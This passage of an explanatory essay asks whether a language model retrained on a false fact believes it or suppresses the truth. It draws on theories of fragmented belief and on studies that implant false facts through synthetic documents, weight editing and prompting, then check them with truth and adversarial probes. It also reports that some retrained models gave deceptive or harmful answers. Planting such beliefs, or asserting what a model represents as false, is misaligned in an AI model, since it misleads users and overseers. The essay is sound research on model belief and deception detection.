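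With these conditions, an experiment could answer the representationalist's question, though the answer might not be a clear yes or no. If a representation met all four conditions to a high degree and still marked 350°F as true while the model said 450°F, that would be strong evidence of suppression. If a representation met them only partly, the model might have an in-between belief. If no single representation met them, the question might need a separate answer for each subject or task.

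The four conditions apply to a model at one time, so they don't address retraining. People's beliefs are mostly stable from day to day and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. Herrmann and Levinstein think a model should also be fairly stable after a little fine-tuning, but they hesitate to make stability across changing weights a condition of having beliefs. A network could therefore count as believing 350°F before retraining and 450°F afterwards, even if the change looked nothing like a person changing her mind.

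## Beliefs divided by context

Most of the theories so far ask what the cake model believes overall. Some philosophers think a mind may have no overall view and may hold several bodies of information, called fragments. Each fragment is consistent in itself, and different fragments guide the mind in different situations. This view is called fragmentation.

### Nassau Street and the railroad

David Lewis gave the standard example in *Logic For Equivocators* (1982), using his own former beliefs about Princeton. He had thought that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan (not the Egan who answered Ramsey, Stich and Garon) imagines how someone with all three beliefs would behave. Asked which way is north, this person points along the tracks when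 he is on the train and across the street when he is on Nassau Street. In either place he says the two are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

He is sincere each time, so he isn't hiding a belief about where north is. He hasn't changed his mind either, since he will point the other way again when he is back on the train. Lewis's explanation was that the whole stock of beliefs never appears at once: "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another."

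Lewis walks confidently in each place, as anyone would who had a consistent but partly wrong map. Egan argues that this doesn't fit the simpler description of him as having a single set of beliefs that contains a contradiction. Someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible layout might choose directions at random, or read up on unusual geometries. Egan takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Seth Yalcin that belief is less like a map than like an atlas, from which we choose a page to guide us.

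An atlas doesn't fully describe a fragmented thinker, because it leaves out when each map is in use. A counterpart of Lewis could use the same two maps the other way round, with the east–west map on the train and the north–south map in the street. The two men would have identical atlases but point in opposite directions.

### Access tables

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. Both questions call for the same piece of information, which he can access only when asked the first.

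They represent Jack with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, meaning a kind of situation in which he has to choose what to do or say, with the information available to him in it. The information may be false. In mathematical terms the table is a function

$$A : C \to I,$$

where $C$ is the set of elicitation conditions and $I$ is the set of possible bodies of information, including one that contains nothing relevant. For Jack, $A(\text{given the name, asked for the apartment})$ includes the fact about 23-H and $A(\text{given the apartment, asked for the name})$ doesn't.

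In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put a full set of degrees of belief in each row. A thinker in condition $c$ should then maximise expected utility as before, but with that row's probabilities, $P_c(s)$, instead of a single $P(s)$. The probabilities in each row must obey the ordinary laws of probability. An agent with one consistent view of the world is the special case in which the table has only one row.

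Here is an access table for the cake model. It is invented, and no experiment has produced these particular results:

| Elicitation condition | Available information | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how hot the oven should be for a cake | Cakes bake at 450°F | Answers 450°F and gives reasons |
| Someone asks for code to run a smart oven | Cakes bake at 350°F | Sets the cake programme to 350°F |
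| Someone asks for the mistakes in a recipe that gives 350°F | Cakes bake at 450°F | Marks the temperature as a mistake |
| A bakery asks what to budget for oven repairs | Nothing relevant | Gives a general figure that doesn't depend on temperature |

If the model always values a correct temperature at 1 and a wrong one at 0, no single degree of belief fits the first two rows. It would choose 450°F in both rows if its degree of belief in 450°F were above one half, and 350°F in both if it were below. At exactly one half, it would be indifferent and we would expect it to waver, but the model in the table doesn't waver in either row.

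Saying that the model is confused about cakes, or that it believes both temperatures, is also not enough to predict what it will do. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. Both are confused about the beard, but the police can't predict from that what either will do next. A cake model that says 350°F and programmes 450°F is as mixed as the one in the table, but only the model that programmes 450°F will burn the cakes.

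Elga and Rayo think no simple principle connects tables to beliefs. They reject the rule that a thinker believes whatever is available to it in at least one row, which would imply that the model in the table believes both 350°F and 450°F. As a rough guide, they use Schwitzgebel's account and ask whether the table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with a belief. The invented table predicts only some of those dispositions for 350°F and some for 450°F, so the model's belief would be in-between.

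Each cell in the table has a definite entry, so a researcher who knew all of them would know which temperature the model uses for each task. The question "Does it believe 350°F or 450°F?" would still have no single answer, and more evidence about these four tasks wouldn't change that.

The table also leaves out how the network produces the information. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and may not care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. An entry of 350°F likewise doesn't imply that the network stores a sentence about cakes, since the network may work out the temperature each time. The table can therefore be used for language models, whose architecture is very unlike ours, but it can't satisfy a representationalist on its own.

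### What the table leaves open

A table with a row for each context can still describe concealment. Elga and Rayo mention that each row could hold a set of values as well as a set of probabilities, since what a thinker cares about may also vary with the situation. Suppose the cake model believes 450°F only to degree 0.1 in every row. When it writes code, it cares about the correct temperature, so 350°F scores 0.9 and it writes 350°F. When asked directly, it cares only about giving the answer its training rewarded, so it says 450°F. This behaviour matches the first two rows of the invented table, but the model has the same belief throughout and suppresses it in conversation.

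Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence about the model's aims, or cases where the two predict different behavior. If the model planned to hide 350°F, it would be strange for it to write 350°F in code that the user is about to read. A reflex or a fragmented belief would explain that pattern better than a plan would. If the model wrote 350°F only where nobody seemed likely to look, a plan would become more plausible.

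In people, too, a difference between what they say and what they do is a poor sign that they are hiding something. To turn a bicycle right, you usually begin by steering left. Competent cyclists do this on every ride, yet most would say the opposite if asked how to turn. They have the information for riding but not for explaining. Elga and Rayo also describe a patient with brain damage who couldn't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but who turned the card correctly when she reached out to post it through. The cyclists and the patient aren't lying, and they haven't changed their minds.

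It is also unclear how finely to divide the conditions that make up the table's rows. "Writing oven code" could be one condition, or a researcher could divide it by programming language, or by whether the user mentioned cakes earlier. Elga and Rayo give two competing requirements. The conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to be a reasonably systematic description. They leave the exact balance open and describe two attitudes to it. A realist thinks there is an objective fact about which table describes a given thinker. Someone who treats tables as models makes no claim about which table a thinker really has, and judges each by its usefulness.

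Time and place aren't enough to distinguish the rows. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker about Ron, who plays expert chess while giving sincere but terrible advice to the people at the next board. Two fragments guide him at once in the same situation. A language model could do the same in a single reply by setting the oven to 350°F in a line of code and adding a comment that cakes need 450°F. Each row therefore has to specify a kind of output as well as a kind of prompt.

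If belief is divided by context, nobody has to say whether the network believes 350°F or 450°F in general, just as nobody has to say which way Lewis thought north was in general. But one can still ask, for each row of the table, whether the network is using its information sincerely. Someone who treats tables as models can also ask whether an entry would stay the same if the rows were drawn differently. On that view, if two equally good tables disagreed about a prompt, the answer for that prompt would be indeterminate too, whereas a realist would say that one of the tables is wrong.

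### Whether fragments are real

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. His example, adapted from Lewis's, is Magellan, a man with inconsistent beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street. The fragmentationist's law would be that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby argues that "active" can only mean that the fragment is guiding your behaviour, which includes your being disposed to act as if its contents were true. The law then becomes the claim that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

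The fragmentation explanation would be that the cake model answers 450°F because questions activate its 450°F fragment. This explains nothing if the answer is the only evidence that the fragment is active. Researchers could instead find out which features of a prompt lead the model to give each temperature, but Norby thinks those findings would be the whole explanation and the word "fragment" would add nothing.

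He also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in psychology. There is good evidence that the brain handles memories of animals separately from memories of tools, for example. But a picture of an octopus may bring back what you know about octopuses without bringing back your beliefs about spiders, although both belong to the animal system. Whether you recall something depends on how recently and how often you have used the memory and on what cues are present. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone shows you the letters "Sal". If each such difference in recall marks a boundary between fragments, the fragments will not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

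Finally, believing something is different from going along with it. If you tell Norby that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, he may talk as if the tooth is gold to keep the conversation moving, while knowing that it isn't. He then acts as if it is gold in some circumstances, which is all that a fragmentationist can require of a belief in general. This objection is especially awkward for retrained models. A model that answers 450°F only because it has learned to play along with a certain kind of question would count as believing 450°F in one fragment, even though playing along is one of the things "suppression" is meant to cover.

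Elga and Rayo have an answer to this last point, because they don't equate believing something with having it in one row. Someone who treats the tooth as gold for one conversation lacks most of the dispositions that go with believing it. But on their view a single entry in a table is not a belief, so a fragmentationist who wants to say that the model believes 450°F when asked and 350°F when coding has to use "believes" in a weaker sense.

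Egan largely agrees with Norby that fragmentationism risks becoming trivial. If a theorist can invent a new fragment for every action, any behaviour will fit, but there should be something a subject could do that would make it wrong to interpret it as acting on beliefs. Egan calls this an open and urgent problem for fragmentationists and mentions two ways to limit the number of fragments. One is to require fragments to match how the mind actually stores information. The other is to apply the ordinary constraints on interpretation, as Elga and Rayo do when they ask for a systematic table.

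A table that meets this second requirement isn't empty, because its predictions could turn out to be wrong. For example, the four cake rows, fitted to 40 prompts, might also predict the model's temperature on 400 new ones. If researchers needed a separate row for each of the 440 prompts, Norby would be right that they had only made a list. Egan also suggests that a full model should include the kinds of evidence each fragment responds to. In his example, the power went out while a friend was watching a film, and the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same electricity. The friend had updated beliefs about the television but not about the computer. For the cake model, the corresponding claim would be that training on questions and answers changes the first row but not the second, which an experiment can check.

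A table that predicts well may still misdescribe a thinker's limits. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, which existing models of fragmentation don't explain. The fourth row of the invented table might be such a case. The model could use 450°F in a short estimate but fail to use it in a long one that also involves wear, labour and the price of parts. The failure would then come from the number of steps rather than from a boundary between cakes and budgets.

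Michael Murez writes in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* that belief fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Elga and Rayo risk explaining too little because they stay neutral about what goes on inside the thinker. Avoiding that risk requires a definite claim about how beliefs are stored, which experiments might show to be false.

### How human fragments might stay apart

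Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make such a claim about people. On their account, the mind stores information in many separate data structures, or fragments, and normally updates one at a time. It removes contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments. It can store the same belief in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject the view that a person's beliefs form a single web, in which any change spreads until the whole is consistent again.

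Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes the dog salivate again, with no further training. The same effect occurs in people, and it can survive as many as 160 trials in which the signal appears without the outcome it had predicted. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the new learning went into a new fragment and left the old one unchanged.

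They also describe an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994) in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the next one withdrew this. Later, 90% of the people who had seen the correction still referred to the oil or gas when answering questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Over 90% could recall the correction when asked, so they knew the new information but reasoned from the old when explaining the fire. The cake model would be doing much the same if it told you that cakes bake at 450°F and then assumed 350°F when estimating oven repair costs.

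On this account, the mind finds fragments by their headings, which are usually places. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, you will recall its meaning faster after someone mentions the café. The mind creates a new fragment in a new environment. In a familiar one, it adds to the fragment that the place brings up, unless the information is important enough to get its own heading. If no heading matches a search, the mind tries another noticeable feature of the situation, then the most recently active fragment, then the largest. Since a search stops when it finds a match, contradictory beliefs in different fragments are seldom retrieved together. When they are, the two fragments merge, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere.

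This gives Norby more than a redescription, because the headings are supposed to predict which information will be retrieved before anyone has seen the behaviour. Cues are also part of the theory, so his octopus example is less of a problem for it. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum call their principle about merging speculative, and they suspect that human beliefs fall somewhere between the single web and full fragmentation. They also see no important difference between two databases with only one available at a time and one database with a search procedure that reaches only half of it. A critic could reply that the second is just a single store with an unreliable index.

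Their account only partly carries over to a language model. By analogy, a model would hold many copies of an old fact that appears in recipes, forum posts and code, and training on questions alone might miss most of them. Merging is less likely to carry over. If you show the cake model its own code next to its answer, it may settle on one temperature for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation will start from the same two answers.

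### Separate storage in trained networks

Experiments can also show whether language models store information in separate forms. Howe and Wingate (2026) constructed a worst case in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words that are each assigned a number. They took a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and copied it up to eight times, so that token $t$ in copy $j$ got the number $jV + t$, where $V$ is the size of the original vocabulary. A text in the second copy has the same structure as that text in the first but shares no tokens with it. At the start of training, the network has no information that the two texts correspond.

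In one experiment, researchers trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, on some 131 billion tokens of web text divided equally among copies of English. A network that treated the copies as the same language would learn about as fast as with one copy, while one that treated them as unrelated would have to learn English again for each.

The results were closer to the second possibility. In a model with 41.9 million parameters, eight copies took five times as many training steps as one copy to reach the same score on new text. More copies also led to a worse final score at every model size. Howe and Wingate attribute this to the space that repeated representations take up in the network. Two copies of English interfered with each other, but a second copy filled with random noise did not harm the first, because it had no structure to learn.

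When Howe and Wingate gave corresponding tokens the same starting values, the network learned as fast as it did with one copy. They could also take a model that had learned one copy, duplicate the parts that handle tokens, and recover the original performance with about 2% of the original training. So these networks can use one body of knowledge for several forms of text, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find that solution.

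The next experiment added translation data, in which the same text appears twice in a row, in two different copies. Models with 14.7 million parameters soon learned to translate almost perfectly, whatever the number of copies. For most numbers of copies, this did not improve their predictions of ordinary text, and in some cases it made them slightly worse. With eight copies there was a phase transition, in which the models suddenly began to share what they had learned across copies once the amount of translation data passed a threshold. The same happened in models with about a billion parameters. With eight copies, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) was 0.35 to 0.44 above that of a model with one copy when up to a quarter of the data was in translated pairs, and 0.19 to 0.24 above it when half or more was. With two copies, more translation data widened the gap.

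In the smaller models, stronger weight decay (which pushes weights towards zero during training) moved the change from eight copies to six when three quarters of the data was in pairs. Howe and Wingate also tried rewarding the network directly for giving the same text similar activations in different copies. With six or eight copies, this closed more than 80% of the gap. It closed about a quarter with four copies and none with two. They have no firm explanation for why fewer copies are harder to unite.

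The translation result matters for the cake model, because it shows that a network can convert perfectly between two forms of text and still not share what it has learned from them. So if the cake model can turn a recipe into oven code, it doesn't follow that the same information lies behind its answers about recipes and its code. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect contradictory fragments to merge when both are active, and Howe and Wingate's models had both forms in front of them in every translated pair. (The comparison is loose, since their copies never contradicted each other.)

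A second experiment used ordinary formats and is closer to Jack's problem with apartment 23-H. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented facts about them, such as a birthplace or an employer, both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A model with 35 million parameters that trained only on biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in a biography. One that trained on both formats completed 18.8%, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. Its results form a measured access table with two rows, in which the facts were almost always available for answering a question but usually not for continuing a biography. Giving each format a separate vocabulary raised the figure for biographies to 51.5%.

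These models are small, and apart from the biography results, nearly all the findings come from a single training run for each setting. Howe and Wingate accept that the effect may disappear in larger models. Their comparison of English and Chinese, in models of up to 620 million parameters, suggested that joint training shared little between the languages, but the models had trained too briefly to show what larger ones would do. They cite work by Calderon and colleagues (2026) in which leading models could recite many facts in Wikipedia-style text but not in answer to questions. One would expect this if the facts were stored separately, but a fault in retrieval would look the same, and Howe and Wingate don't claim that separate storage is the cause.

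They also trained their networks from scratch on copies with the same content, and never retrained one copy to contradict another. Their results show that networks can learn the same thing twice without connecting the two, so a network could plausibly hold 350°F in one form and 450°F in another. Whether retraining a real model on a false claim has this effect depends on how far the claim spreads beyond the format used to teach it.

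## Experiments that implant false facts

The cake example comes from a larger experiment in which Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in language models and measured how far each one spread. They tested the retrained models with both behavioural tests and probes, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

"Belief depth" is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pre-training. It has three components. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, and robustness is whether the model sticks to it under scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model's activations for the implanted claim resemble its activations for true statements. A fact can score well on one component and badly on another, so the measure allows for cases between believing a fact and not believing it.

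### Twenty-four facts and three methods

The researchers sorted the facts by how strongly they would conflict with a model's earlier training. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts expert knowledge |
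| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but nothing more basic |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his "Liberation Day" tariffs in 2025 before they took effect | None, because the training text ends earlier |

The cake fact is in the egregious class, which proved the hardest to implant. (In the full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.)

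Slocum and colleagues tried three methods, usually on the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and with one fact at a time. The simplest was prompting. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 system prompts (instructions given before the user's first message) that presented the false fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept whichever worked best.

For mechanistic editing, the researchers used AlphaEdit. It searches for a layer that holds the existing fact and alters a weight matrix there so that the activations for the subject lead to the new answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, it allows only changes that barely affect how the matrix handles activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break each long description of a false world into short claims.

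The last method was synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers mixed in web text and began each generated document with a short tag, which they left out of the training loss. The tag made the model even less likely to mention the fact unprompted.

Claude 4 Sonnet then classified each answer as fitting the false world, fitting the true one, or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded the ambiguous answers. Excluding them makes the scores easier to interpret, but an in-between belief might well produce ambiguous answers, so the scores may overstate how decided the models were.

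### Using the fact elsewhere

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with downstream tasks (the smart-oven code), causal implications (the kitchen safety protocols) and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions (the bakery's maintenance budget). Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the false facts in all three, though less often in downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. Mechanistic editing often implanted one aspect of a fact without connecting it to anything else.

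One of the subtle false facts was that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for help with a failing trading algorithm, the model trained on documents cited Marconi and proposed building the effect into the algorithm. It cited her again when they asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. The mechanistically edited model answered that question by recommending a balance of courses and did not mention the discovery.

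Although the synthetic documents were in English, the models gave the implanted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. Howe and Wingate's small networks often failed to share what they had learned between copies of one language, but that worst case evidently doesn't hold for every model and every fact.

The prompted models did about as well on generality as the models trained on documents, but prompting doesn't change any weights, so everything the network had stored about gravity or cakes was still there. A model can therefore use a claim consistently across tasks by going along with it.

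### Resistance to pressure

Slocum and colleagues applied three kinds of pressure. They warned the model, in a system prompt, that its recent training had included something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text that assumed the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

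In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the implanted version, they passed it by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said it had failed. In the debate, the trained model defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story was "problematic".

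Most facts taught by synthetic documents held up in this way. Egregiously false ones were much more fragile, especially when the researchers asked the model for a critique, or described the true and false worlds side by side and asked which was more likely.

The researchers also told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly once they asked it to examine its own reasoning. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm, so the pretence conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the model trained on documents.

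This is good evidence that the trained model isn't doing what a model does when told to pretend, but training could still produce a more stubborn kind of role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises this worry about synthetic document fine-tuning, and also worries that the resulting beliefs depend on context. It suggests that this dependence comes mostly from a belief's content, not from how the model acquired it. The large differences between Slocum and colleagues' four classes fit that suggestion.

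Some kinds of pressure did make the trained models return to the true facts. They often switched back when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of those facts. Switching back is weak evidence that they had a hidden belief in the true facts, because models tend to accept search results. Unmodified models were about as easily swayed by results that supported the false facts.

A model that still had the old fact might also recover it by thinking for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering. They lengthened its reasoning, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to think for a full working day. No method consistently made it give up the false facts. In one transcript the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It changed its position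 partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and away from it on plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues offer another explanation, that training may never have taught models to use extra reasoning to question what they already accept. The test also stopped at about 1,200 tokens, because past that point the model only repeated itself. Many current models reason for much longer, so this result may not apply to them.

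### What two kinds of probe found

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about which categories things belong to, such as whether the Colombian airline La Urraca is a company. They fitted the probe to the edited model's layer 35 activations at the last token of each statement, then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. The score is the proportion of questions on which the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

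The score was high for most classes of fact and low for the most egregious. On its face, this favours belief revision over suppression.

But the prompted model also scored highly, although it drops the claim under pressure and the trained model mostly keeps it. The probe therefore can't have been detecting that difference. It did detect a difference when the researchers added the warning about false training, which lowered the prompted model's score more than the trained model's. The probe was also less reliable on statements in chat form, where even the unmodified model scored highly.

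The standard probe shows whether implanted claims broadly resemble true ones, but claims that do might still differ from real knowledge in some way. In a second, stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues looked for such a difference by training adversarial probes on data in which the implanted falsehoods were labelled as false.

The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they hadn't implanted for comparison. They used synthetic documents to implant the true facts too, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim had come from such documents. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out.

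These probes still identified most of the implanted false facts as false, but they failed on all the after-cutoff facts and on three of the five before-cutoff facts. The facts they missed were linearly indistinguishable from true statements, meaning that the method found no weighted sum of activations that separated the two. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes identified more of the before-cutoff facts as false, but still none of the after-cutoff ones.

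One probe therefore classified many implanted facts as true that the other classified as false. The two experiments used different models, one of which had learned 40 facts at once, so some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. But the probes also use different criteria: the first classifies a claim by its resemblance to ordinary truths, while the second can use any difference that carries over to other facts.

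Slocum and colleagues caution that a distinguishable representation need not mean disbelief. They examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. Some of the features the probe relied on respond to false claims, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the researchers think the probe relied on this difference. Someone who learned a fact from a sensational magazine might likewise remember it as surprising and still believe it.

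An adversarial probe could distinguish an implanted false claim from a true one because the network secretly disbelieves the false claim, or because it sincerely believes the claim but acquired that belief in an unusual way. A probe's failure is more informative than its success. If no probe can tell the false claim about Dustin Johnson from a true one, the network is less likely to hold a concealed record that the claim is false, although a linear probe could miss a record of another kind or in another layer.

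### The model with two laws of gravity

One of the retrained models learned that the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^3},$$

when the true law has $r^2$. Doubling the distance would then divide the force by eight instead of four. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the cube law, it correctly identified the law as false.

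The simplest suppression account is that the square law survived the training, which only stopped the model from using it to answer questions. The old law came back when the model looked for errors because that was a different task. This explains how the model could recognise the mistake. Deliberate concealment explains it less well, since a model trying to hide its belief would be unlikely to reveal it to the first person who asked for a critique. Suppression would also have to cover the model's calculations as well as its statements. If the model uses the cube law whenever it solves a physics problem, the square law has little of the influence a belief normally has.

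Someone who thinks the model revised its belief can point to the wording of the critique test, in which the researchers attributed the text to a different model with some false beliefs and asked precisely what was false in it. Even a sincere believer in the cube law might remember that textbooks disagree and guess that this was the "error". But the Kansas model received the same request and repeated its false result, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. A defender of revision would also have to claim that the belief about gravity was weaker, perhaps because so much pre-training text contains the square law.

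In-between belief fits the reported behaviour best. The model has many of the dispositions that go with believing the cube law, but it denies the law in a common kind of situation, and nothing seems to excuse the denial. An access table would list the cube law for solving problems and the square law for finding errors, and there might be no answer to which law the model believes overall. The table would not show whether the network stores both laws, or stores one and works out the other from cues in the request.

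A useful further test would be to have the model critique a text that states the true law. If it also called the square law false, it would probably be finding fault with whatever it was given to criticise. If it found no error, it would be using the square law more generally in its criticism. A more varied set of physics problems, some to solve and some to check, would show whether the division really falls between solving and checking. For example, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to complete an orbit under the true law and 16 under the cube law.

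The researchers found a related effect when they asked models to correct their own answers. The falsehood was easier to detect when they attributed an answer to a different model than when they told the model it had written the same text itself. Access can therefore depend partly on who is supposed to have made a claim.

### Paraphrases and varied documents

Slocum and colleagues also investigated why some claims spread further than others. In one experiment they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. The sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description of the false world, all generated from one instruction, to many types of document on many topics.

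Varying the training documents made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved scores on downstream tasks, causal implications and Fermi estimates. Two models could therefore state equally firmly that cakes bake at 450°F, while only the one trained on varied documents used that temperature in its oven code. Training on paraphrases is closer to teaching a model a sentence than to changing its belief about baking temperatures.

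Slocum and colleagues also trained models on invented conversations about the facts. These worked as well as documents if the models learned from both sides of the conversation, but less well if they learned only from the assistant's replies. Making the documents look realistic or cite credible institutions made little difference, but stating the claim clearly and never contradicting it helped. Implanting a claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more if the claim was implausible. The probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.6 on most measures.

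Open warnings had surprisingly little effect. The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the egregious facts and left the others almost unchanged. The facts did not take hold in a different experiment, which trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt listing the false claims and telling the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt, the model gave the true answers. It had learned to pretend when instructed, which is a simple and well-understood kind of suppression.

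Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did almost the reverse. Before training on their "instructed" data, they removed the instruction to assert the false claim, so nothing marked the answers as pretence. The retrained models asserted the false claims in answer to new questions, and so did models trained on the "immersive" data, with its description of a world where the claim was true. To look for a difference inside, they used a truth probe to calculate

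$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores for true and false statements of the fact, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive $m$ means that the probe still rates the truth well above the trained claim. At zero or below, the false claim has caught up or overtaken it.

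For most of the 12 facts, immersive training pushed $m$ below zero. By this measure, instructed training tended to leave more of the old belief, even though the models asserted the falsehood just as readily. Models with a higher $m$ also gave more misaligned answers (harmful or deceptive ones, for example) to unrelated questions. Across the instructed models, the correlation between $m$ and the share of misaligned answers was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model misbehaves because it asserts what it represents as false. Twelve facts is a small sample, however, and $m$ can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same $m$ behaved worse after instructed training than after immersive training.

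They had already found a sharper disagreement between measures in models that they trained on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In open conversation, the models gave answers about as wrong as those in their training. In multiple-choice questions, they still assigned more probability to the correct answer. The truth probe had become worse at telling the kind of falsehood the models were trained on from the truth. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have reported suppression or revision with equal confidence, depending on the measure.

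### How far trained claims spread

Later work on editing supports the conclusion of Slocum and colleagues that changing a stored fact rarely changes what follows from it. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether the consequences of an edit carry over while unrelated facts about the same subject stay unchanged. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores on a 7-billion-parameter model of 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME, an older editing method. Looking up the new fact and putting it in the prompt scored 0.44, the highest of any method tested on that model.

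Training on text can also change a fact for some questions but not for others. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pre-training of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of true and false text about well-known facts. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most of the models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or above they gave it 79% to 91% of the time. As the share of false text rose, unclear answers became rarer, falling from 35% to 15% in one model. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that the training overwrites the old fact instead of just creating doubt about it.

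Their comparison of question formats makes that conclusion less certain. In one example, the false fact was that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When 10% of the training text was false, the model gave false answers if it had to fill in a blank or answer in a fixed data format. It gave them in response to a plain question, or a paraphrase of one, only when all of the text was false. If training had overwritten the true fact, it should have been missing from every format. Instead, at most mixtures of true and false text, both answers were available, and the form of the question determined which one appeared.

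Churina and colleagues also examined how the network's preference between answers changed from layer to layer. When asked about a horse-like animal with black and white stripes, the retrained network favoured "zebra" over "okapi" in its early layers, as it had near the start of the extra training, then switched to "okapi" at about the ninth layer. This could mean that the old belief survives until something later in the network overrides it. But this is a single question, and the early preference may only reflect the association between stripes and zebras.

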